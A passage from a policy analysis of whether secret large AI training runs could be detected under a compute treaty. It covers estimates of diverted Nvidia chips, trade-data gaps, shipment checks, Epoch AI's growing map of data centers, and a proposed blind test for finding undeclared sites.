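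The estimate depends on how much smuggling remains undiscovered. Public allegations covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of all diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which could easily differ from the rate for chip smuggling.

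A single case of suspected chip diversion can involve enough compute for a forbidden training run. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The apparent gap of 50,000 chips equals about 111,000 H100-equivalents. These allegations are largely unproven in court, but either quantity would be about seven to nine times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

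C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure with possible ties to China. It examined six months of government records and says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

Trade statistics offer separate evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the Supermicro case's price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, that would be roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents, some of which may already be counted in the known cases. Trade figures can also disagree without any smuggling, such as when the countries have different rules for goods that pass through a third country.

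This method has the same weakness as accounting by totals inside a fleet. Hardware for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $280 million at that price, less than a tenth of the gap. Ordinary discrepancies will probably grow as trade in servers grows. The method also depends on honest customs records, which a government with a secret project may not provide.

Checking individual shipments avoids some of these problems. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people, including an Nvidia employee and two Super Micro employees, in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). The defendants allegedly claimed that the servers were for a rented facility in Taiwan, but the facility did not have enough rack space or power for them. Investigators can compare any shipment with its stated destination in this way. As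 the chip market grows, these checks require more inspectors but don't become less accurate.

Smuggled chips are not necessarily in secret data centers, however. The smugglers were evading American export controls, and the buyers may use the chips in facilities that the Chinese government knows about and might declare under a treaty. The smuggling figures therefore show that someone could supply a secret site, but not that anyone has built one.

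### The growing map of known data centers

The best evidence that outsiders can keep up with growth comes from Epoch AI's public map of AI data centers. In November 2025, the map covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It covered 26 percent by the end of March 2026 and 46 percent by 3 December, although the world's stock roughly doubled between March and December.

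The progress is less clear in absolute terms. The first row of the table uses the figures Epoch AI published when it introduced the map. The last row assumes that about 40 million H100-equivalents were running in early December 2026, which fits recent sales growth.

| Date | On the map (million H100-equivalents) | Not on the map (million) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 31 March 2026 | 5.2 | 15 |
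| 3 December 2026 | About 18 | About 22 |

The amount of unmapped compute probably grew between March and December, even though its share of the total fell. But the 90 percent interval for December coverage runs from 30 to 79 percent, which would leave between 8 million and 28 million H100-equivalents unmapped. The unmapped amount may therefore have fallen by almost half since March, or nearly doubled.

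Much of the improvement came from searching more. The original map covered 13 large sites in the United States, and the current one covers 96 sites in several countries. This suggests that monitors can keep pace with growth if they expand their work too. It is weaker evidence of how easily they could find a site whose owner wanted to hide it.

Epoch AI's researchers usually start from published information, such as company announcements, news stories, building permits and social media posts, including Elon Musk's posts about his own data centers. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A government hiding a data center would publish no permits and could choose an unfamiliar design.

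Researchers sometimes find sites they were not looking for. While searching an Ohio business park for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites. A systematic search can therefore find data centers without a specific tip, at least where large ones are already common.

Images can also expose false or mistaken claims by owners. The Federation of American Scientists describes a data center in the United Arab Emirates whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Satellite images from that month showed the foundations were still unfinished. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at SpaceXAI's Colossus site, which had permits for 15. Monitors therefore don't have to trust an owner's statements, but in both cases they already knew where to look.

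The map's sites are also much larger than the ones that matter most here. In late November they averaged about 157 megawatts of computing equipment, almost 16 times the 10-megawatt limit. Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could together hold a significant amount of compute. The map's success with giant data centers is encouraging for a treaty limit of 10^27 FLOP, but it gives little reason to think a 10-megawatt site with the latest chips would be found.

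Mapping lawful sites still helps the search for secret ones. Each site mapped leaves analysts with one fewer building to investigate and fewer chips whose location is unknown. Mandatory declarations under a treaty could fill in most of the map, so analysts could concentrate on the buildings and chips still unaccounted for.

A blind test would better show how well analysts can find undeclared sites. A cooperative government could select some data centers of 5 to 50 megawatts, keep their locations from the analysts, and see how many they find without help from permits or announcements. Some of the sites should be in existing buildings, and some should have owners who try to conceal them. If the government repeated the test every year with new sites of the same power, it could also measure whether the growing number of lawful data centers was making the search harder.
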